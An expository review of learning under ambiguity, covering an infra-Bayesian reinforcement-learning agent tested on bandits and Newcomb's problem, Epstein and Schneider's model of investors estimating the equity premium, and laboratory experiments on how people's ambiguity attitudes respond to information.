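Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and others have developed since 2020, starts from the view that no manageable set of models can contain the real world, which includes the agent itself and others who may predict its behaviour. An infra-Bayesian agent averages over uncertainty for which it has a sensible prior and takes the worst case over the rest. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built the first working version of such an agent for simple problems.

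The agent stores a set of evaluators. Each evaluator has a probability distribution $\mu$ over histories, a scale $w$ and an offset $d$, and assigns the value $w\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[f]+d$ to a plan with return $f$. The agent picks the plan whose lowest value across the set, its *lower expectation*, is highest. After an observation, it restricts each $\mu$ to the histories that are still possible and adds to $d$ the expected return from the histories the observation ruled out. It then rescales the set. With only one evaluator, this is ordinary Bayesian updating.

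The offset makes the agent stick to its plans. In the three-colour urn, let $b$ be the probability of black, and suppose the agent planned to bet on black or yellow. When it learns that the ball is not yellow, the offset becomes the probability of yellow, $2/3-b$. Before rescaling, black is worth $b+(2/3-b)=2/3$ under every prior, while red is worth $1/3+(2/3-b)=1-b$, which may be as low as $1/3$. The agent therefore stays with black without having to enlarge its set of priors. It does this because, like Hanany and Klibanoff's agent, it lets a prize it can no longer win affect its choice.

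Aryal and colleagues first confirmed that the infra-Bayesian agent behaves exactly like a Bayesian in four ordinary bandits when it has a single evaluator. They then tested it on a bandit with two arms whose success rates could change at every step, between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The agent always chose the second arm, which guarantees a success rate of at least 0.4. It did better in the worst case than Bayesian agents that were certain of a single pair of rates, but they acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would make the same choice.

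Another experiment used Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts 10 dollars in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave an open box containing 1 dollar. The agent correctly took only the closed box when the predictor was more than 55 per cent accurate. The agent was given all the rules in advance, so the experiment tested how it makes decisions, not how it learns.

The most informative experiment was a two-armed bandit with a trap. One arm gives a reward with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent does not know which is which. In a risky world, the better arm also has a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent averages over which arm is better but takes the worst case over whether the world is risky. The baselines were Thompson sampling and a greedy Bayesian agent, which always picks the arm with the highest expected reward.

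| True chance of a risky world | Agent | Prior chance of a risky world | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| | Thompson sampling | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| | Thompson sampling | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
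| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| | Thompson sampling | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did much better than Bayesian agents with a badly wrong prior, but no better than a greedy Bayesian agent with the right one. In mostly safe worlds, its caution led to a high regret of 39.6. The figures imply that each run had 100 pulls and that each pull of the trapped arm had a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, so this regret means the agent took the worse arm 99 times out of 100. It learned which arm was better but avoided it because it might be trapped.

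A Bayesian could avoid the disaster without a very accurate prior. At those odds, the trap lowers the better arm's expected reward by 10 in a risky world, while the arm's advantage in a safe world is 0.4. A greedy Bayesian that knew which arm was better would therefore avoid that arm as long as it gave the risky world a probability above 4 per cent. But one that starts with a probability of 1 per cent usually discovers the trap only by suffering the loss.

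The implementation handles only problems with finitely many outcomes, no changing state and a small set of hypotheses. Even on these, its regret grows in proportion to the number of steps. The trap experiment tested a wrong prior rather than misspecification, because every agent's models included both the safe and the risky worlds. Aryal and colleagues did not test a trap that was missing from all the models.

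## How people and investors learn under ambiguity

The arguments so far concern how an agent ought to learn, which may differ from how people do learn. Epstein and Schneider applied their model to the stock market, where investors have decades of data but still cannot precisely estimate the *equity premium*, the average return on stocks above that on a safe asset.

### An investor with data since 1926

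The investor sees monthly US stock returns, adjusted for inflation, from January 1926. She can hold stocks or an asset that pays a guaranteed 2 per cent a year, and she can trade often. Her utility is the logarithm of her final wealth, so any doubling of her wealth is worth the same to her.

Let $\bar r_t$ be the average log return over the first $t$ months, $r_f$ the safe return and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of monthly returns, which is 19 per cent in annual terms. A Bayesian who starts with no firm view of the premium puts this share of her wealth in stocks:

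$$\omega^B_t=\frac{\bar r_t+\tfrac12\sigma^2-r_f}{\sigma^2}.$$

The numerator is the estimated premium. The amount of data does not appear separately, so five years of returns lead to the same holding as fifty if they give the same estimate. Uncertainty about the average return makes stocks riskier for the Bayesian, but after ten years of data it adds less than 1 per cent to the variance of monthly returns, and it adds nothing in the limit of continuous trading, which the formula describes.

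The cautious investor uses the learning model with several likelihoods. She thinks the average return has a fixed part, which she can learn, and a part that may shift it by up to $\bar\lambda$ in either direction in any month. The re-evaluation test keeps every value of the fixed part within $b_\alpha\sigma/\sqrt t$ of the sample average, where $b_\alpha=\sqrt{-2\log\alpha}$. If she looks only one trade ahead, her holding is

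$$\omega_t=\max\{\omega^B_t-D_t,\,0\}+\min\{\omega^B_t+D_t,\,0\},\qquad D_t=\frac{\bar\lambda+b_\alpha\sigma/\sqrt t}{\sigma^2}.$$

If the lowest premium in her range is positive, she buys as much as a Bayesian who believed that value. If the highest is negative, she sells short, which means selling borrowed shares to profit from a fall in price. If the range spans zero, she stays out of the market, because buying loses money at the low end and short-selling loses money at the high end.

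With $\alpha=0.15$ and $\bar\lambda=0$, the formula gives:

| Years of data | Estimated premium needed before she buys (per cent a year) | Reduction in her holding, $D_t$ (percentage points of wealth) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16.7 | 461 |
| 35 | 6.3 | 174 |
| 51 (December 1976) | 5.2 | 144 |
| 79 (December 2004) | 4.2 | 116 |

If $\bar\lambda$ is 0.001 a month, the required premium is 1.2 percentage points higher and the holding is 33 points lower. Both differences remain however much data accumulates.

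Between 1960 and 2004, the Bayesian holds an average of 176 per cent of her wealth in stocks, borrowing to do so. Her holding has no upward trend and is higher in the 1960s than at the peak of the 1990s boom. The cautious investor's holding rises from 5.8 per cent in December 1976 to 59.3 per cent in December 2004. By the formula, about 28 of those 53.5 percentage points come from her greater confidence. The other 25 come from a higher estimated premium, which raises the Bayesian's holding by the same amount.

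Greater risk aversion does not make the Bayesian behave like the cautious investor. Raising her coefficient of relative risk aversion from 1 to 5 lowers her average holding to about 35 per cent, but the holding varies little over time. A 30-year horizon adds a slight upward trend. At the average estimated premium, she would hold 21 per cent after 35 years of data and 27 per cent after 79.

This calibration does not test the model, because Epstein and Schneider calculated the holdings from chosen parameters and historical returns without comparing them with what real investors held. A test could compare investors who estimate the same premium from different amounts of data, since the Bayesian formula gives them equal holdings and the cautious one does not. Rising stock ownership would be weaker evidence, because cheaper trading could also cause it.

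### Buying stocks as insurance against future news

An investor with a long horizon may buy stocks even when she estimates that their premium is negative. Suppose she has five years of data, an estimated premium of −15 per cent a year and a horizon of ten years. She puts nearly 30 per cent of her wealth in stocks. An investor who looked only one trade ahead would hold no stocks, because the estimate is within 16.7 percentage points of zero.

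She does this because she expects to profit from the market only if the premium turns out to be clearly positive or clearly negative, so her prospects are worst when the estimate is near zero. If the estimate starts at −15 per cent, high returns would move it towards zero and worsen her prospects, but her stocks would also gain, which insures her against that news. When the estimate is slightly positive, she sells short for the same reason.

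A Bayesian with logarithmic utility has no such motive, because her best holding today does not depend on what she will learn later. The cautious investor's best holding does depend on it, because the least favourable probability of a high return depends on how that return would affect her future prospects. With 35 years of data, the effect is small. Finding that inexperienced long-term investors buy stocks after bad returns would support this part of the model, though people who expect prices to bounce back would also buy then.

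### The Bayesian who would imitate her

For any two dates, a Bayesian with a suitable prior could choose the same holdings as the cautious investor. Epstein and Schneider calculate that to match the investor's holdings in December 1976 and December 2004, she would have to start in 1926 with a prior mean for the premium of −6.41 per cent a year and a standard deviation of 0.88 per cent. They describe her as essentially convinced that the premium is negative. She would also hold a short position in stocks in every year before 1963, whereas the cautious investor has more than 20 per cent of her wealth in stocks in the early 1960s.

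The printed standard deviation of 0.88 per cent roughly reproduces the two holdings only if it is a monthly figure multiplied by $\sqrt{12}$, the usual way to annualise the variability of returns. Her uncertainty about the average annual return is then about 3 percentage points, so her prior carries as much weight as 39 years of data and gives a positive premium a probability of about 2 per cent. This prior is strongly pessimistic, but less dogmatic than the printed figure suggests. If 0.88 per cent were her uncertainty about the average annual return, her prior would carry as much weight as 466 years of data, and she would still be selling short in 2004.

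### Do ambiguity attitudes fade with information?

In the laboratory, researchers can control what people observe and try to separate two reasons someone might undervalue an uncertain bet: a low estimate of the chance of winning, and a dislike of not knowing that chance.

Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2018), in *The Effect of Learning on Ambiguity Attitudes*, developed a method for studying this effect and split ambiguity attitudes into two parts: pessimism, which lowers the value of every uncertain bet, and *likelihood insensitivity*, which makes people treat different chances too much alike. For example, an insensitive person might bet on an event with a probability of 0.2 as if it were 0.3, and on one with a probability of 0.8 as if it were 0.7. In a model with several priors, insensitivity corresponds to the width of the set of priors and pessimism to the weight on the worst prior.

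In their experiment, subjects made choices about stocks after seeing different amounts of information about past prices. More information reduced insensitivity but had little effect on pessimism, so choices moved towards expected utility without reaching it. A model with several priors and a single likelihood would predict roughly this, since the set of beliefs narrows with data while the person remains as cautious as before about the remaining ambiguity. Subjects may have still departed from expected utility because they considered several likelihoods, or because they had not seen enough data.

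Insensitivity is hard to build into a theory of learning. *Do Bayesians learn their way out of ambiguity?* studies agents who put some weight on an ordinary probability distribution and the rest on the best and worst outcomes. Under three standard updating rules, their ambiguity grows with the sample. For one of these rules, full Bayesian updating, the reason is easy to see. If the initial weight on the extremes is $\delta$ and the ordinary distribution gives the observed data a probability of $P$, the new weight is

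$$\frac{\delta}{\delta+(1-\delta)P}.$$

Any particular long sample is very improbable, so the weight approaches one as the sample grows. With $\delta=0.1$, it reaches 0.99 after ten tosses of a fair coin. These models describe a single choice fairly well but predict the opposite of the change that Baillon and colleagues found.

*Belief Formation and Belief Updating Under Ambiguity* (Li and Wilde, 2019) measured beliefs separately from attitudes. Its laboratory experiments estimated each subject's distribution of beliefs over the possible scenarios, before and after new information. Beliefs and updating rules varied widely across subjects. For most subjects, Li and Wilde could reject the hypothesis that the subject considered all scenarios equally likely, which is the usual assumption about a Bayesian facing an unknown urn. But most subjects showed no bias towards pessimism or optimism.

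That counts against explaining cautious choices by a pessimistic prior, which a Bayesian would need in order to imitate them. It fits theories that separate beliefs from attitudes toward ambiguity, such as the smooth model.

Li and Wilde also rejected Bayesian updating, because most subjects adjusted their beliefs too little. Subjects adjusted about equally to good and bad news. Slow updating is therefore a serious alternative to ambiguity as an explanation for why people under-react to data. Someone who has a single belief and moves it only part of the way to the Bayesian posterior may look like someone holding on to several theories.

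### Signals that are hard to interpret

To test whether people consider several likelihoods, an experiment has to make the meaning of the evidence ambiguous. Epstein and Halevy (2023), in *Hard-to-Interpret Signals*, did this with an urn of ten balls that was equally likely to hold nine red and one black or one red and nine black. Subjects bet on a colour for a prize of 20 dollars, then stated what known chance of winning the same prize they would consider as good as their bet.

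Next they learned the colour of a ball from a second urn, which contained the same ten balls plus equal numbers of red and black. The control group knew that five of each colour had been added. The treatment group knew only that either no balls had been added, which makes the draw informative, or 45 of each colour had, which makes it nearly useless. Subjects valued their bet again for each colour that might be drawn.

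A Bayesian's two new valuations must average to the original one, since the two colours are equally likely to come out. This holds whatever the Bayesian believes about the number of extra balls, which makes it a good test. The main accounts predict these valuations for the treatment group:

| Account | Before the draw | After a favourable draw | After an unfavourable draw | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
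| One prior, both second urns equally likely | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| One prior, certain that 45 of each were added | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Several priors (0.4 to 0.6 for the better first urn), one likelihood | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| One prior, several likelihoods | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.18 | 0.36 |

Only the last account predicts a large fall in the average. A worst-case agent assumes a favourable draw came from the diluted urn and an unfavourable one came from the undiluted urn. The re-evaluation test makes no difference because both second urns give each colour a probability of one half.

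Epstein and Halevy recruited 154 subjects and analysed 129, excluding those who switched back and forth in the choice lists or valued the bet less after a favourable draw than after an unfavourable one. The results for all 154 subjects were similar. In the table below, a subject counts as neutral if the average was within 2.5 percentage points of the original valuation.

| Average compared with the original valuation | Control group (60) | Treatment group (69) |
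|---|---|---|
| Lower | 20% | 32% |
| About the same | 50% | 32% |
| Higher | 30% | 36% |

The neutral share fell from 50 to 32 per cent, a statistically significant drop (p = 0.018, one-sided) that supports the idea that ambiguous signals make people less Bayesian. The evidence for aversion in particular is weaker. Twelve people in the control group and 22 in the treatment group had a lower average, but this difference could be due to chance, and more people in the treatment group had a higher average than a lower one.

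The separate responses also count against the most pessimistic version of the theory, in which a worst-case agent with the full set of likelihoods would value the bet at only 0.18 after an unfavourable draw. After that draw, 64 of the 69 subjects valued it above the Bayesian benchmark of 0.32, while most valued it below 0.68 after a favourable draw. Epstein and Halevy point out that this is consistent with subjects believing that the second urn was probably the diluted one. Slow updating or insensitivity would produce much the same pattern.

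But a single belief about the second urn cannot explain why fewer subjects' valuations averaged out. A narrower set of likelihoods could explain both findings for ambiguity-averse subjects. If a person thinks the chance that balls were added is between 0.6 and 1, the worst-case valuations are 0.53 and 0.35. Both are closer to one half than the benchmarks, and their average is 0.44. Subjects with a higher average need a different explanation, such as a liking for ambiguity.

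Some of the departures from Bayes' rule were probably mistakes in calculation. In the control group, 21 of the 30 people who valued the original bet at about 0.5 also updated roughly as Bayesians, compared with 9 of the 30 who valued it differently. In the treatment group, the figures were 16 of 32 and 6 of 37, respectively. This link may reflect how well people combine probabilities in stages, since it also appears in the control group, where nothing was ambiguous. However, whether or not people valued the original bet correctly, a smaller share updated roughly as Bayesians in the treatment group than in the control group, so poor calculation of this kind does not explain the whole difference.

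### Messages that may be false

Shishkin and Ortoleva (2019), in *Ambiguous Information and Dilation*, tested whether news can make a bet less attractive whatever the news is, as the theory of dilation predicts. Their subjects were 91 Princeton undergraduates, who could win 20 dollars by betting on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn with 50 balls of each of two colours. After valuing this bet, they faced a similar one with a message about the colour drawn. Whether the message was true depended on the colour of a chip drawn from a bag of 100, which held chips of two colours in unknown proportions.

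Suppose a cautious person thinks the chance that a message is true is between 0.2 and 0.8. Before the message, each colour has a known chance of 0.5. Afterwards, the chance of either colour is anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8, so the worst-case chance falls from 0.5 to 0.2 whichever colour the message names. Full Bayesian and maximum-likelihood updating give the same answer, because each message has a probability of 0.5 under every theory about the chips.

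Shishkin and Ortoleva classified people by comparing their valuations of a bet on the 50-50 urn and a bet on an urn with unknown contents. After excluding two subjects with inconsistent answers, they classified 35 of the remaining 89 as averse to ambiguity, 37 as neutral and 17 as ambiguity-seeking. The median averse subject valued the bet on the unknown urn $2.50 less than the bet on the 50-50 urn. If the averse subjects were as unsure about the chips as about the balls in the unknown urn, the message should have lowered their valuations by a similar amount.

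After receiving the information, 57 per cent of the ambiguity-averse subjects did not change their valuation, 31 per cent lowered it and 11 per cent raised it. About half of the averse subjects valued the information at zero, and 37 per cent would have paid to avoid it. Among subjects who liked ambiguity, 59 per cent raised their valuations.

A Bayesian who thought the message equally likely to be true or false would also leave the valuation unchanged. But, as with Ellsberg's urns, a single prior cannot explain why ambiguity-averse subjects preferred the 50-50 urn. A model with several priors can explain this preference, but under the standard updating rules it predicts that valuations will fall, and only a minority of subjects lowered theirs.

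Shishkin and Ortoleva consider two kinds of explanation. One is a different updating rule, such as Hanany and Klibanoff's, in which people remember their plans. A person who planned to bet on red whatever the message still has an even chance of winning and so has no reason to lower the valuation. However, Shishkin and Ortoleva note that two other experiments, by Dominiak and colleagues (2012) and Bleichrodt and colleagues (2018), found more support for consequentialism, which this rule violates, than for dynamic consistency.

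The other explanation is that people ignore information when it would make them worse off. This fits the contrast between subjects who were averse to ambiguity and those who liked it. Ignoring such information is also sensible for a cautious person here, but the standard worst-case models do not allow for it.

The experiment is therefore evidence that most cautious people don't respond to this kind of message as dilation predicts. Information may still create ambiguity in other cases. Epstein and Halevy cite a 2017 study by Giustinelli and Pavoni in which foreign-born students in Italy became more unsure about general school curricula as they received information about the education system.

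### Good news from an untested source

Liang (2020), in *Learning from unknown information sources*, studied sources whose accuracy might be high or low. Suppose a source reports on two equally likely outcomes and is equally likely to be 90 or 50 per cent accurate. A Bayesian treats it as 70 per cent accurate, so the probability of the better outcome rises to 0.7 after good news and falls to 0.3 after bad news. A worst-case agent that allows for both levels of accuracy uses 0.5 after good news and 0.1 after bad news, so it ignores good news and reacts more strongly than the Bayesian to bad news.

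Liang's subjects fell in between. The published version, *Learning from Unknown Information Sources*, reports that they reacted less to news from uncertain sources, especially good news. It attributes this to a combination of insensitivity and aversion. In the example, insensitivity might move the two probabilities to 0.62 and 0.38, and aversion might then lower each by 0.04, to 0.58 and 0.34. The reaction to good news would then be much weaker than the Bayesian's, and the reaction to bad news only slightly weaker.

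Slow updating alone would not make people respond differently to good and bad news. Li and Wilde's subjects did not show this difference, but that may be because Li and Wilde measured beliefs separately from attitudes. Ambiguity aversion could affect how people value a bet without affecting what they believe.

Liang also found the pattern in how stock prices respond to analysts' earnings forecasts. Prices reacted less to forecasts from analysts with no track record, particularly when the news was good. This is the closest of these findings to a field test of Epstein and Schneider's ideas, though it concerns how investors interpret news rather than how their stock holdings grow. Bayesian learning could also explain the result, since investors may expect newcomers to be less accurate and too optimistic.

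In the experiment, people's reactions to information of uncertain accuracy were uncorrelated with how they valued bets with uncertain odds. This supports Epstein and Schneider's use of separate sets for likelihoods and priors. It also means that one cannot use someone's choices in Ellsberg's experiment to predict how they will respond to an unfamiliar source.

### Preference, suspicion or mistake

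None of these experiments settles whether ambiguity aversion is rational. *Is Ambiguity Aversion a Preference* proposes that it may be a reaction to knowing less than someone else. In a typical Ellsberg experiment, other people know what is in the ambiguous urn. When the experimenters removed this asymmetry but left the odds unknown, subjects preferred the ambiguous bet.

The result supports Al-Najjar and Weinstein's suggestion that people bring a reasonable wariness of bets into the laboratory. Maxmin has trouble describing this behaviour, because the set of possible odds can be the same whether or not anyone else knows the contents of the urn. The wariness may still be justified in the stock market, where some traders know more than others.

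*Learning about the Ellsberg Paradox reduces, but does not abolish, ambiguity aversion* found that instruction removes some of people's ambiguity aversion. The part it removes looks like a mistake, while the rest could be a considered preference or a habit that one explanation is not enough to change.
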